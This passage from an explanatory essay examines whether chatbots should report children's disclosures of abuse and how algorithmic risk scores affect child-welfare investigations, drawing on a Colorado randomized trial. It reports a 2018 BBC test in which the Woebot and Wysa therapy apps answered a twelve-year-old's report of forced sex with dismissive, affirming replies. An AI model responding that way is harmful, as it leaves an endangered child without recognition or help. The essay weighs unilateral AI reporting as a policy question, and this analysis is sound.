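| The other parent would protect the child | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| The other parent would side with the abuser | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two-thirds of the children would be worse off if the chatbot told the other parent than if it kept quiet. Two-thirds would also be worse off if it called the authorities than if it told the other parent, and two-thirds would be worse off if it kept quiet than if it called the authorities. Whatever the chatbot does, another option would have been better for most of the children, so it cannot find the least harmful option by comparing pairs this way. Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking actions by expected welfare, which cannot produce a cycle. Here the three options tie at an average of 2. GFS's standard also avoids the cycle, provided the judge scores every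 placement on the same scale.

An AI system would act on its own estimate of harm, which might be wrong. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that outsiders can work out from what a system does roughly how much harm its internal model predicts, relative to a default. That could help a regulator find out why a chatbot had called the police, but the regulator would still have to check whether the prediction was accurate.

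### When a child confides in a chatbot

The question is already practical. According to *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), published by Virginia's legislative staff, 64 percent of American teenagers use chatbots, and many users turn to them for emotional support. American legislators introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law.

The legal duties are mild so far. The ABA Journal reports that New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI and to offer crisis resources to anyone who expresses a wish to self-harm. Huntington notes that Character.AI, a company whose companions are popular with young people, had added a similar pop-up message. These measures leave the user to decide whether to seek help, which is close to what Goldstein meant by the least intrusive response, but a girl who is afraid of her stepfather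 may not call the number.

Every state requires human therapists to report suspected child abuse, but when Huntington wrote, technology companies had no duty to act on what children told their chatbots. She describes a 2018 BBC test of Woebot and Wysa, two mental health apps that Britain's National Health Service had recommended. The tester wrote that she was twelve and being forced to have sex. Woebot replied that this showed how much she cared about connection, and Wysa said she seemed to be doing well overall. Woebot's developer later restricted it to adults, while Wysa remained open to minors after safety updates.

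Huntington (2026), in *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law*, asks whether lawmakers should require therapy chatbots to report abuse. In her earlier article, she finds the case for a duty stronger if a government recommends the app, but notes that more reporting may hurt marginalized families. GFS apparently opposed mandatory reporting by people, so they would have opposed this duty too. The BBC test suggests that a better first step is for the app to tell the child that she is describing a crime and how to get help. An app that cannot recognize a plain statement of abuse is not ready to decide when to report it.

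An adult user has a stronger claim to be left alone than a child does. In *Medical care for the child at risk* (1977), Goldstein described an adult as having the capacity and authority to decide what is best for himself, and a parent as someone the law presumes able to decide for his children too. Huntington finds a similar distinction in the law on violence, where courts do not ask for a child's agreement before removing her from an abusive parent, but an adult with a violent partner can generally choose whether to seek a civil protection order. By this reasoning, a chatbot should not call an adult user's family merely because it predicts that the call would do more good than harm. A child's case is harder because the person with authority to decide for her may be the one hurting her.

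### Scores for reports of child abuse

Algorithms already affect which families the state investigates. Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reported families to visit, choosing about 30 percent. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial randomly assigned whether the team could see an algorithm's score for each of 4,681 children, with all the children in a household in the same group.

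The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past dealings with the agency and did not include the new allegation. The estimated chance was below 0.5 percent at a score of 1 and 48 percent at a score of 20, so more than half of even the highest-scoring children would be expected to stay at home. Workers could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the discussions where it was available.

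Besides the fall in injury admissions, access to the score lowered a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit by 0.05 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 5 percent of the time, and a fall in injuries as large as the observed one about 7 percent of the time. The share of children with extremely high scores on the harm index fell from about 1.5 percent to 0.6 percent, a comparison the researchers had not planned in advance. The tool's lead developer also helps lead the research program that includes the study. The evidence is encouraging, but another trial by people with no connection to the tool would make it much stronger.

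Workers did not simply investigate the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they paid more attention to what had changed and to the current allegation. GFS largely overlooked this way of improving intervention without intervening more.

The score may also have reduced unequal treatment. Without it, the teams investigated Black children with low scores far more often than other children with low scores. With it, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. But the trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

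Other agencies have had worse experiences. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, report that 26 states had considered predictive tools by 2021 and 11 were using them. Los Angeles County, Illinois and Oregon dropped theirs. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a tool similar to Colorado's, researchers found that decisions based on the score alone would have been racially biased, and that call screeners reduced the bias by overriding the score. The screeners had been told so little about the tool that they made a game of guessing how it worked.

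Saxena and Guha observed a child welfare agency for two years and found that algorithms created less visible work for caseworkers, who had to collect data for the algorithms and repair the decisions and procedures they disrupted, on top of their usual caseloads. One simple tool did help families, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly. The Colorado workers had comparable advantages, since they had trained on examples, knew what information went into the score, and discussed each case as a group.

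Grimon and Mills could not legally let the algorithm decide cases alone, so they estimated what would have happened if it had. Workers who could see the algorithm's score probably protected children better, and treated them more equally, than the algorithm would have alone. Forcing workers to investigate every child above a certain score would probably not have helped either. A system that could read the allegation or talk to the child might do better, but it would need its own trial before anyone let it act without a caseworker.
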